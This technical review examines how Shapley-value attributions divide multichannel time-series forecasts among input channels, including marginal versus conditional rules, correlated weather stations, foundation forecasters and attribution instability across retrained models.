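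On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 relied on the calendar channels more than Chronos-2 did, but they made its forecasts worse. Its error rose from 0.602 with no calendar channels to 0.614 with one and 0.633 with two.

Target encodings also make it harder to hide the target's history, because they are calculated from it. Kreusel and colleagues calculate the averages once from the full history and keep them when they hide parts of the past target, so a coalition without the past load can still contain its average weekly profile in the calendar channel. They do this to measure how much a model relies on the encoded profile instead of the past values. But a reader who takes the calendar's bar to be the effect of knowing the date would overestimate that effect.

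### Can the models use a simple relation?

An informative channel can also receive a small contribution because the model fails to use it. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, tested this using covariates whose relation to the target was known exactly. In the easiest test, the covariate was a copy of the target, including its future values, so the model only had to reproduce it. For road traffic, with a week of history and a 24-hour horizon, the copy reduced squared error (on rescaled data) from 0.401 to 0.003 for TabPFN-TS and from 0.193 to 0.056 for Chronos-2.

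A harder test combined three covariates into one target:

$$\text{target} = \sqrt{\text{traffic}} + \text{electricity} - \text{solar}^2$$

With the same history and horizon, the covariates reduced TabPFN-TS's error from 0.361 to 0.001. Chronos-2's error rose slightly, from 0.186 to 0.200, and also rose in the other three combinations of history length and horizon. In a further test, Chronos-2 did better relative to TabPFN-TS when the target depended more strongly on its own previous value. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that TabPFN-TS benefits from pretraining on many artificial regression problems.

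Kreusel and colleagues also gave the models a copy of the target as a covariate. On their nine datasets, the error was 0.03 for TabPFN-TS-3 and 0.08 for TimesFM-3, but about 0.30 for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2. Chronos-2's error without covariates was 0.69, so it used the copy but was far from reproducing it.

These covariates extended into the future, whereas Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested covariates that stop at the present but run ahead of the target. For random walks, they supplied a copy of the target shifted in time so that it revealed the coming values. Chronos-2's error fell only slightly, from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of a forecast that repeats the last value.

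They found a similar weakness in forecasts of the flow of the Delaware River, where changes in the water level take about 14 hours to travel between two gauges. Adding the upstream gauge reduced Chronos-2's error by 5.9% and the error of DLinear, the small linear forecaster, by 24.2%. The two models ended up almost equally accurate because Chronos-2 had been better without the upstream gauge. Chronos-2 can learn to use such covariates, since further training on artificial examples improved its accuracy by 17–24%, depending on the measure. Without this training, an explanation of Chronos-2's forecast would probably assign the upstream gauge a small contribution, which would describe the model correctly but would be a poor guide to how the water level upstream affects the flow downstream.

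The same weakness is probably not the main reason for the small covariate shares in the German load forecasts. TabPFN-TS does much better than Chronos-2 in the tests by Berthelier and colleagues, but its covariate share is only about two percentage points higher.

### Does withholding remove the replacement problem?

Withholding a channel avoids unrealistic combinations such as January temperatures with July demand, but the analyst still has to supply a forecast for the empty coalition. Hertel and colleagues use the mean load over the previous 48 weeks for Chronos-2 and over the previous year for TabPFN-TS. With seven players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/7 in each player's Shapley value, so raising its forecast by 70 megawatts would lower every player's contribution by 10 megawatts.

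The assumption can affect more than one coalition. Kreusel and colleagues describe using the mean of the target's history as the forecast whenever none of its four periods is visible. A covariate that joins before any of the four periods then cannot change the forecast, and this happens in one fifth of the orders. If a holiday flag lowers the forecast by 100 megawatts whenever some history is visible, its contribution is −80 megawatts, and each period of past load receives −5 megawatts of the holiday effect.

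Software that accepts missing values may fill them in. Kreusel and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 would replace them with zeros or interpolate between the neighbouring values, which would reveal part of the hidden information. They had to mark the hidden positions inside the model instead.

A foundation model also learns a covariate's effect from examples in the history. Hiding past load removes those examples, so part of a temperature effect may be attributed to load. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) shows that leaving a column out of both TabPFN's examples and its new rows is equivalent to retraining it without that column. The 128 coalitions for TabPFN-TS are therefore more like 128 separately fitted models than one model with some inputs hidden.

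A model fitted without a channel can make up for the loss by using correlated channels. This brings the result closer to a conditional value function. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, estimate such a function, the average forecast given the visible inputs, by having TabPFN predict another model's output from those inputs alone. Withholding differs because the forecaster predicts the outcome $Y$ instead of the full model's output $f(X)$. But if the full forecast were the true average outcome given all the inputs, the two would agree:

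$$E[f(X) \mid x_S] = E\big[E[Y \mid X] \mid x_S\big] = E[Y \mid x_S]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the visible inputs. Covert and colleagues treat separate models trained on each set of inputs as their most reliable approximation of the conditional approach. On census data, filling hidden inputs with default values gave very different explanations from those obtained with the separate models. Hertel and colleagues state that SHAPformer distributes the contribution among correlated inputs.

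These studies did not test this argument on Chronos-2 or TabPFN-TS, so applying it to them is an inference. The equation can hold only approximately, because neither model is an ideal forecaster and the German study explains the median forecast instead of the mean. Still, the German results fit the argument. The holiday flag receives little credit in Chronos-2 on Sundays, when the past load already reveals the weekly pattern. The four periods of past load also receive similar shares of the credit in Chronos-2, although one covers a single day and another covers more than 40 weeks. If any one of them were enough to recover the daily cycle, each would receive a quarter of the credit for it, even if the full model took the cycle from only one of them.

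## How do correlated input series change the split?

Methods that withhold channels tend to spread credit over every channel that carries the same information, including channels the model ignores. In the demand example, the two weather stations usually agree, and the forecaster uses only station A. Station B can still receive anything from none to half of the credit for the temperature effect, depending on how closely the stations agree and how the method fills in a hidden channel.

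### Two ways to fill in a hidden channel

For a coalition $S$ with visible values $x_S$, a marginal value function averages the forecast over past values of the hidden channels, $X_{\bar{S}}$, without regard to the visible ones:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

A conditional value function averages only over values that are likely given the visible ones:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

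Many papers call the first rule interventional and the second observational. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the inputs are independent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains that the marginal rule assumes independence only between the visible inputs and the hidden ones, which leaves the hidden inputs linked to each other. When both stations are hidden, their replacement readings come from the same past hour and usually agree.

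Charts labelled "SHAP" often show marginal values, although Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional rule. They suggested the marginal rule as an easier approximation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list KernelSHAP as conditional by definition and marginal in practice.

To compare the rules, we assume that the two stations' readings are jointly normal, each with a mean of 10, with equal variances and a correlation of $r$, and are independent of current demand. As before, demand is 110 and both stations read 14.

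Under the marginal rule, a hidden station A averages 10 degrees whatever B reads. Revealing A therefore always adds 8 to the forecast and revealing B adds nothing, so the split is 8 for A and 0 for B.

Under the conditional rule, a reading of 14 at B is evidence about A. If B is visible and A is hidden, the expected reading at A is $10 + 4r$, which raises the expected forecast by $8r$. Revealing A then adds the remaining $8 - 8r$. In the opposite order, A adds 8 and B adds nothing. The averages are

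$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[8 + (8 - 8r)\big] = 8 - 4r, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[8r + 0\big] = 4r$$

Demand contributes 6 under both rules, so the total is 14 either way.

| Correlation between stations | Marginal: A and B | Conditional: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 and 0 | 6 and 2 |
| 0.95 | 8 and 0 | 4.2 and 3.8 |
| 1 | 8 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

At a correlation of 0.95, almost half of the temperature effect goes to a station whose coefficient is zero.

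The conditional split can look stranger still when correlated channels disagree. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with two inputs of equal variance, measured from their means. Written as an average over the two orders, it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\beta_A + r\beta_B)\,x_A\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_A\,(x_A - r x_B)\big]$$

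The first bracket is what A adds when it comes first, and the second is what it adds after B. Swapping the subscripts gives $\phi_B$. Suppose in one unusual hour station A reads 11 and station B reads 14, with a correlation of 0.95. Temperature raises the forecast by 2, and the marginal rule assigns all of it to A. The conditional rule assigns −1.8 to A and +3.8 to B. A's share is negative, even though its reading is above average and its coefficient is positive, because 11 degrees is well below the 13.8 expected from B's reading.

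Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, show that this kind of misranking becomes more common as correlation grows. They count an input as more influential if it recovers the prediction more accurately by itself. By this measure, station A is more influential in the unusual hour, because it recovers the temperature effect exactly while B overstates it by 5.6, yet B has the longer bar. In linear models with two inputs, the region where conditional Shapley values pick the less influential input expanded when the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.6. Their remedy learns how much weight to give small and large coalitions. It drops the requirement that the contributions add up, so it can rank channels but cannot divide a forecast among them.

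### The argument for giving an unused channel nothing

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule with a causal argument that Rozenfeld sets out. They separate the quantities in the world, such as the weather at the two stations, from the numbers in the model's input. The quantities in the world may influence one another, but the input numbers do not. If we type 14 into the cell for station B, the cell for station A stays as it was. To measure what an input number does to the forecast, we should therefore set it ourselves and leave the distribution of the other inputs alone:

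$$E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big] = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The $do$ on the right means setting a value from outside instead of observing it. Station B gets zero because changing its input can't change the forecast. The conditional split still satisfies Shapley's axioms, but it violates a stricter condition that applies to the model's formula instead of the coalition values.

Rozenfeld also argues that the conditional rule should be avoided because it treats correlation as causation. If the temperature at A caused the temperature at B, a Shapley value computed in causal order, with A revealed first, would give A the full 8 and B nothing. If B caused A instead, B would get $8r$ and A would get $8 - 8r$. The conditional split is the average of these two answers, but neither causal order fits real weather stations, which both respond to the same weather.

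The arithmetic is correct, but it counts against the conditional rule only if we read the contributions causally. If we read them as information instead, B's 3.8 means that someone who knew only B's reading could already predict most of the temperature effect, which does not require either station to influence the other. But an operator cannot learn from this what the forecaster did, which is what most readers of a channel plot want to know.

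Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the marginal rule on a case where the goal is to explain the model itself. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, reset up to ten inputs to their averages in each order, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one.

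This result follows almost directly from the definition, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the inputs, and an input's marginal value in a linear model is the change in the output from resetting that input to its mean. The experiment shows what marginal values are useful for, but it provides little evidence about nonlinear forecasters.

### The argument against impossible inputs

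Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In the linear case, the explanations are wrong only if the conditional values are taken as correct. The marginal split of 8 and 0 accurately describes the demand forecaster's formula. The objection is much stronger for a neural network, because training does not determine how the network behaves on inputs that never occur.

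Suppose the two stations always agree in the training data, and a network has learned the demand formula plus an extra term that adds 3 megawatts for every degree by which A exceeds B. The term was always zero in training, so it never affected a forecast and nothing in the training data counted against it. The marginal calculation makes the term nonzero. With A at 14 and B reset to 10, the temperature effect is 8 + 12 = 20 instead of 8. Revealing A first therefore gives A +20 and B −12, while revealing B first gives B 0 and A +8. The averages are 14 for A and −6 for B. The conditional rule always keeps the two readings equal and gives each station 4.

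An operator who wants an explanation of today's forecast has little use for bars of 14 and −6 that come from a situation that never occurred in the network's data. Defenders of the marginal rule can reply that the extra term is part of the model and would matter if one thermometer broke. Rozenfeld regards such problems as practical, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation.

KernelSHAP tests models on unrealistic inputs, and Kumar and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on these inputs, which made the explanations look fair. Kumar and colleagues also note that ordinary data preparation leads to impossible inputs. If a third input is the product of the first two, replacing it separately almost always breaks that relation. A forecaster that takes both a raw series and its moving average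 would have the same problem.

The conditional rule has an advantage when the model is only a means of learning about the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. At every cutoff in the ranking, the top genes by conditional value included more of the 40 than the top genes by marginal value. When the lasso drops a gene that matters and keeps a correlated one, the conditional rule gives the dropped gene some of the credit.

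Switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, gave a similar benefit without conditional values. A channel's marginal share can therefore change when the analyst trains a different model on the same data.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes a risk model that uses its first input and ignores the second, which is correlated with the first. The explanation a person needs depends on what the inputs are. If they are a convict's reoffending record and race, the convict needs to know that the model does not use race. If they are a high heart rate and obesity, a patient may want to know that obesity matters, since losing weight could lower the heart rate. That advice relies on medical knowledge that obesity affects heart rate, because the correlation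 alone would not support it.

### Adding a copy of a channel

Conditional values also depend on which channels the analyst includes in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a duplicated input, and the same thing happens with the weather stations. Suppose the data include a third station, C, whose readings are an exact copy of B's. The forecaster ignores both. Station A is now revealed first in only a third of the orders, and in the rest at least one of the other stations has already provided most of its information. With a correlation of 0.95, the contributions are

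$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(8) + \tfrac{2}{3}(8 - 8r) \approx 2.93, \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}(8r) \approx 2.53$$

Station A's share has fallen from 4.2 to 2.93, although the model, the forecast and the weather are the same. The two ignored stations now have 5.07 between them. More copies would reduce A's share further, so the channel the model uses could look minor in a data table with many overlapping weather channels.

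Chen, Janizek and colleagues observed this effect in a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to US health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, it received importance even though the model did not use it, and the importance of the other inputs fell. They suggest using this behaviour to check whether a model relies on permitted inputs that stand in for a sensitive one, since conditional values can reveal that the excluded input still carries information about the predictions. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

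Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a catch-22, and they doubt that Shapley values suit most explanatory purposes. The problem for a channel plot is narrower. The marginal rule credits only channels that the formula uses, but it can test them on impossible histories. The conditional rule keeps the histories plausible but can credit channels that the formula doesn't use.

### Histories that never occur

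Time series make both problems worse because most of their inputs depend strongly on each other. If every hourly reading on a summer day is 25 degrees and the yearly mean is 10, replacing one reading with that mean makes the temperature fall by 15 degrees and recover an hour later. Treating each of the 24 readings as a separate player gives about 16.8 million coalitions, and all but two mix real readings with replacements. A neural forecaster that responds to sudden changes may react more to these artificial jumps than to the missing information.

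Treating the whole channel as one player removes the jumps but leaves the conflict between channels. Zhao and colleagues' weather data from Jena include both air temperature and potential temperature, which is air temperature adjusted to a standard pressure. If we reset one to its mean and leave the other unchanged, the two channels imply different air temperatures. This conflict matters because the forecaster may rely on either channel. In their recurrent network, potential temperature contributed more on average to forecasts of air temperature than any other channel, including past air temperature.

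Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement value changed the timing of the top channel's influence in each forecaster. They replaced the training mean with values predicted by a normal distribution fitted to each channel's history. The average lag of the influence moved by about one time step or less in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, and by about three in the ninth. This is reassuring for plots of when a channel matters, but the replacement values came from other readings of the same channel, so the test provides little evidence about how credit moves between channels that rise and fall together.

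### Two near-copies of one signal

Zhao and colleagues also simulated eight channels to test the effect of redundancy. Two were equally noisy copies of an unobserved signal that determined the target, and the other six were noise. They defined the pair's joint value as the increase in squared error when both copies were hidden, then measured what percentage of it each method assigned to the pair. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

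| Correlation between the copies | Shapley values of cells | Removing one input at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

A short calculation suggests why removing one copy at a time gives about half of the joint value. Suppose the network forecasts the signal as the average of the two copies. Hiding both loses the whole signal, and we can set that squared error to 1. Hiding one loses half the signal, which gives a squared error of 0.25, so the two separate removals add up to 0.5. In a Shapley calculation, restoring the first copy reduces the error by 0.75 and restoring the second reduces it by 0.25. Averaged over both orders, each copy gets 0.5, so the pair gets all of the joint value.

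Zhao and colleagues treat the two methods' results in the bottom row as indistinguishable because both spreads are so wide. If each copy is the signal plus independent noise, lowering the correlation to 0.20 reduces the redundancy but also raises noise to 80% of each copy's variance. The pair then has little joint value, and percentages of such a small number vary a lot from one seed to another.

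A control experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the results in the first column may be less general. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with the eight whole channels as players, which let them compute exact Shapley values. The pair received 347% of its joint value, with a spread of 124 percentage points, and the split between the two copies was uneven. The researchers suggest this happened because the coalitions are different and because hiding one copy's entire history while the other stays visible creates a very unrealistic input. Shapley values guarantee only the total over all players, so a redundant pair's share may not be sensible. This is a problem for per-channel plots, where whole channels would otherwise be the natural players.

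### Grouping and better replacements

The simplest remedy is to give correlated channels one shared bar. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the Shapley values of dependent inputs, and *groupShapley* (2021) calculates values for groups directly. In the demand example, the shared bar for the two stations is 8 under both rules, whatever the correlation. The chart no longer shows which station the forecaster used, but an operator who wants to know the effect of temperature doesn't need that detail.

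Grouping resolves the disagreement between the marginal and conditional splits only if the groups are independent of each other, and temperature also affects current demand. Suppose that the temperature group and demand are each one standard deviation above their means, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The marginal split is still 8 for temperature and 6 for demand, but the conditional split is 7.5 and 6.5. Merging these two as well would give a single total of 14, without showing how much comes from each.

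Another remedy is to draw the hidden values from their conditional distribution. If the inputs are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected hidden values are

$$E[X_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar{S}} + \Sigma_{\bar{S}S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

For 14 channels with 24 lags each, $\Sigma$ has 56,616 separate entries to estimate. Neighbouring lags make $\Sigma_{SS}$ difficult to invert reliably. A normal distribution also fits some channels poorly, such as a holiday flag or a rain gauge that usually reads zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that sampled estimates of conditional values converge more slowly as correlation increases.

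A poor conditional model can be worse than none. Zhao and colleagues used a joint normal distribution to reconstruct hidden readings and compared it with using the training means. In the electricity transformer data, the distribution did worse than the means for 22 of 72 sets of hidden cells. It did worse for none of the 72 sets in the Jena weather data and none of the 72 in the exchange rate data. An analyst can run this check before trusting a conditional plot, since the hidden values are known.

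Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, replace a lag with a predicted value. Their first method predicts the lag from the other lags by linear regression and measures how much the forecasts or their errors change after the replacement. Their second method is for Shapley values, where several lags are missing at once, and fills in each missing lag with a one-step forecast from the model under study.

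Cardenas and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated series that depends on its first and third lags but not its second. With the one-step method, the first and third lags received the highest scores for both a classical linear forecaster and a neural network. The replacements are more plausible than a column of means, but with the one-step method, a poor forecaster supplies poor replacements. They also restrict the method to forecasters of a single series, so how it would treat channels that move together remains an open question.

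For the two stations, the regression method would replace A's reading with 13.8, the value predicted from B. The forecast would fall by only 0.4, and replacing B's reading would not change it. These scores measure what each station adds beyond the other, so they do not divide the temperature effect of 8 between the stations. Two redundant channels can both score close to zero even if the forecast depends heavily on the information they share.

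Michiels and colleagues keep the conditional value but split each bar into a part from the model's direct use of the input and a part from the information the input carries about hidden inputs. At a correlation of 0.95, station A's 4.2 is entirely direct and station B's 3.8 comes entirely from its correlation with A, so readers can see that the forecaster does not use B. Station A's direct part still differs from its marginal value of 8, because it measures A's reading against the value already expected from B.

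Their experiment on Boston house prices reflects this difference. They used each type of score to choose which inputs of a linear model to change. Choosing by marginal values raised the predicted price most when they reset the chosen inputs to ordinary averages, while choosing by the direct parts worked best when they used averages conditional on the unchanged inputs. As with the loan experiment, both results follow from the formulas. The split bar is probably the most informative version of a conditional plot, but it requires the same conditional distribution as the original value.

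### Adding causal knowledge

Causal variants of the Shapley value use knowledge about which inputs affect which. If the analyst specifies that the weather drives both stations, then setting the temperature at B from outside does not change the temperature at A, and the split returns to 8 and 0. With two river gauges, by contrast, a change upstream reaches the downstream gauge, so the upstream channel could receive credit even if the forecaster uses only the downstream one.

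Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, use only the orders that reveal causes before effects. They do not need a complete causal model, and time supplies part of the order because a later reading cannot cause an earlier one. But the resulting plot can give most of the credit to a reading that the forecaster ignores. Suppose a forecaster uses only the latest temperature, and the last two readings are both 14 with a correlation of 0.95. Revealing the older reading first gives it 7.6 of the total attribution of 8 and leaves 0.4 for the latest.

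Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation, while Rozenfeld sees it as a strength because the assumptions are at least explicit. The assumptions are hard to check, particularly when a cause that affects several channels is missing from the data.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) adds confidence intervals to conditional Shapley values. The method scores each input across a whole dataset by how much it reduces the squared difference between the full prediction and the prediction expected from the known inputs. It does not give intervals for the attributions in a single forecast.

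With 500 observations and independent inputs, 95% intervals for importance contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. Correlation between inputs reduced this coverage. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.6, coverage was 93% for the first and 78% for the second. At 0.9 it fell to 73% and 68%, and Gnasso reports that more data did not fix the problem. The importance estimates remained sound, but the intervals were too narrow. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either giving the whole group of correlated inputs one importance score or estimating the uncertainty with a bootstrap.

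Many forecasting inputs are that strongly correlated. The theory also assumes independent observations, but forecasts from overlapping input windows share most of their data. The intervals would need further work before an analyst could rely on them for a forecasting model.

One of Gnasso's simulations closely resembles the two stations. The model is $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$, and an unused input $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true conditional importance is 2.72 for $x_1$ and 1.28 for $x_2$, while the marginal values are 4 and 0. $x_2$ was significant in all 60 simulated datasets under the conditional test and in 5% of them under the marginal test, as expected by chance. Both tests worked correctly, so a significant conditional score does not show that the model uses the channel.

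### Which version do analysts find clearest?

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values in a study of 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews on subjects such as credit risk, maternal health and payment fraud. They saw a risk score, a bar chart of contributions and short written reasons, or in some cases no explanation. The layout was always the same, so only the numbers and the reasons derived from them differed.

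Participants rated the study's joint-marginal version clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average. This version draws each hidden input separately from its own past values. It therefore ignores correlation even among the hidden inputs and produces more unrealistic combinations than the ordinary marginal rule. The ordinary marginal and conditional versions had odds of 1.18 and 1.23 times the average, and neither difference was statistically significant. Filling hidden inputs with zeros was the most confusing choice, with odds 0.57 times the average.

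No version reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions. Conditional values made participants more confident, with odds of higher confidence 1.58 times those without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to trust a model without helping them judge it. This is a particular concern for conditional plots, which can show a long bar for an input the model ignores.

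The comparison was not entirely even, because the study used a fast approximation for every version, and the approximation was less reliable for conditional values. It agreed with a slower reference calculation on the most important input 63% of the time for conditional values and 82% of the time for the joint-marginal version. The cases were also single rows of a table, whereas an analyst reading a forecast would face dozens of lags and several channels that move together. The study did not test whether the same version would be clearest for forecasts.

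## Do accurate forecasters agree on which channels matter?

Models that make the same forecast can attribute the temperature effect to different stations. The effect can shift as much between these models as it can when a method fills in hidden channels differently for a single model. In the demand example, both stations read 14, 4 degrees above the baseline, and temperature adds 8 to the forecast. The original model has coefficients of 2 for station A and 0 for station B, but any two coefficients that add up to 2 give the same forecast of 114.

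Suppose the original model is correct apart from random variation with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. Suppose also that each station's readings have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and that the correlation between the stations is 0.99. The table compares four models.

| Coefficients of A and B | Forecast | Marginal contributions | Conditional contributions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
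| 2 and 0 | 114 | 8 and 0 | 4.04 and 3.96 | 100 |
| 0 and 2 | 114 | 0 and 8 | 3.96 and 4.04 | 102 |
| 1 and 1 | 114 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 100.5 |
| 5 and −3 | 114 | 20 and −12 | 4.16 and 3.84 | 104.5 |

If $a$ is the coefficient of station A, the temperature effect is

$$a(A-10) + (2-a)(B-10) = 2(B-10) + a(A-B)$$

The choice of $a$ therefore affects the forecast only when the stations disagree. In this example they typically differ by only about 0.7 degrees, so the data provide little evidence for choosing between the models. An analyst would need about 3,200 hours with independent errors before the gap between the first and third models reached two standard errors.

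The conditional contributions are almost the same for all four models because they mainly describe the information in the readings.

### Looking at every good model

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001: several quite different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, write it as

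$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

where $L(f)$ is the model's error, $L^*$ is the lowest error in the class of models and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. They compared 19 neural forecasting architectures on 11 datasets and found that near-optimal models often gave substantially different forecasts, some of them predicting changes in opposite directions. A limit on the average error does not control which hours the errors fall in. When two models start from the same baseline forecast but reach different forecasts, their contributions must differ too, because they have different totals.

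Some researchers therefore report importance over the whole set of good models. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each good model as a vector of its reliance on each input. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) discusses an earlier method that gives the lowest and highest reliance among good models. In the demand example, if the two coefficients still add up to 2, a 1% tolerance in squared error allows station A's coefficient to range from 0.59 to 3.41. Station A's contribution then ranges from 2.3 to 13.7 and station B's from −5.7 to +5.7, so even the sign of B's bar is uncertain.

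*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* also finds that slight changes in the data can change importance scores computed over a Rashomon set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) mentions another option, reporting only the orderings that hold for every good model. The two stations have no such ordering, because B has the larger coefficient whenever $a$ is below 1.

### The collinearity theorem

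Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs can meet three requirements at once if good models disagree about the order. They start from a score $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$ for the importance of input $j$ to model $f$ over a whole dataset, such as its average absolute Shapley value. They then define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if $j$ ranks above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
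- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of contributions.)

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, one model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. The proof starts with a complete ranking, which must put one of two correlated stations above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is also stable, it is the same for every model, so it puts A above B even for a model that relies more on B, and it is not faithful to that model.

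Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. They acknowledge that the result nearly restates its assumption, since one fixed ranking cannot match models that disagree. The result matters in practice only if trained models do disagree.

One argument that equally accurate forecasters can disagree about which channels matter is based on symmetry. Suppose a model forecasts demand from readings at two stations, and swapping the stations throughout the data would not change the joint distribution of the readings and demand. Swapping the model's two inputs would then give a model with the same expected error but the opposite ranking of the stations. For example, coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 would become 0.8 and 1.2. If the training procedure is random, treats both inputs alike and never produces an exact tie, each ranking appears in half of the trained models on average.

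Most pairs of channels are not exactly interchangeable. For these, Caraker and colleagues approximate the flip rate, the chance that a retrained model reverses the usual order, as

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance between the two inputs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average gap equals one standard deviation, about 16% of retrained models rank the two inputs in the opposite order.

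### How far the theorem reaches for forecasters

The ranking of two correlated inputs is a coin flip only when they also matter about equally. In Lending Club loan data, the borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found their order stable because age contributed about three times as much. In breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance had a flip rate of 48%. The paper's summary omits the condition of similar importance and describes ranking collinear pairs as a coin flip.

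It is unclear how similar the two inputs' effects must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the effects, one of the paper's simulations gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%, so neither provides a general threshold.

The assumption best fits channels that are near-duplicates, such as two neighbouring weather stations. There is no reason to expect it to hold for the target's own history and a holiday flag, which contain different information. Caraker and colleagues ran one small time-series test, using 50 boosted-tree models and 30 features derived from five simulated series. Of the feature pairs derived from the same series, 27% had flip rates above 10%. The highest was 51%, for a raw series and its five-step average. However, the flip rate averaged 9% for same-series pairs and 14% for pairs from series in different correlation groups, so correlation was not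 the only cause of the reversals.

The theorem concerns average importance, but Caraker and colleagues also argue that rankings for single predictions are at least as unstable on average. This does not follow in general. For example, suppose one model has coefficients of 1.1 for station A and 0.9 for station B, and a second model has the reverse. If both stations' readings vary equally, the models rank the stations in opposite orders overall. But in an hour when A reads 14 and B reads 11, A contributes 4.4 and B contributes 0.9 in the first model, compared with 3.6 and 1.1 in the second, so both models rank A first.

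A ranking can also reverse when the contributions hardly change. With both stations at 14, their contributions are 4.4 and 3.6 in one of these models and 3.6 and 4.4 in the other. Under the theorem, this reversal counts the same as a change from 8 and 0 to 0 and 8, which would matter far more to someone deciding which thermometer to maintain.

These findings don't invalidate an attribution plot for a single deployed forecaster. Caraker and colleagues agree that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking of its channels. But after retraining the model, an operator may mistake a change in the plot for a change in what drives demand. This problem doesn't arise with a foundation model used without further training until the operator switches to another version or model.

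### What ties and groups can rescue

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, retrains the model many times, averages the importance scores and reports inputs as tied if the remaining gap is too small to trust. They recommend at least 25 models. With averages over 25 models, the order of the two tumour measures still reversed 30% of the time, and by their formula, reducing this to 5% would take about 120 models. They report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every 50-model average probably used the same models.

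An average over many models does not explain the forecast of the model in use, and it depends on which models are included. Averaging the marginal contributions of the four models in the table gives 8 for A and 0 for B, the same as in the original model. This happens only because the table includes a model with coefficients of 5 and −3 but not one with −3 and 5.

Grouping works better for a single forecast. If we add the two stations' contributions, the temperature bar is 8 in all four models, and the operator doesn't have to retrain any model. We have to add them before taking absolute values, because adding the absolute contributions would give 32 for the model with coefficients of 5 and −3, and 8 for the others. The group report that Caraker and colleagues recommend has this weakness because it totals average absolute values.

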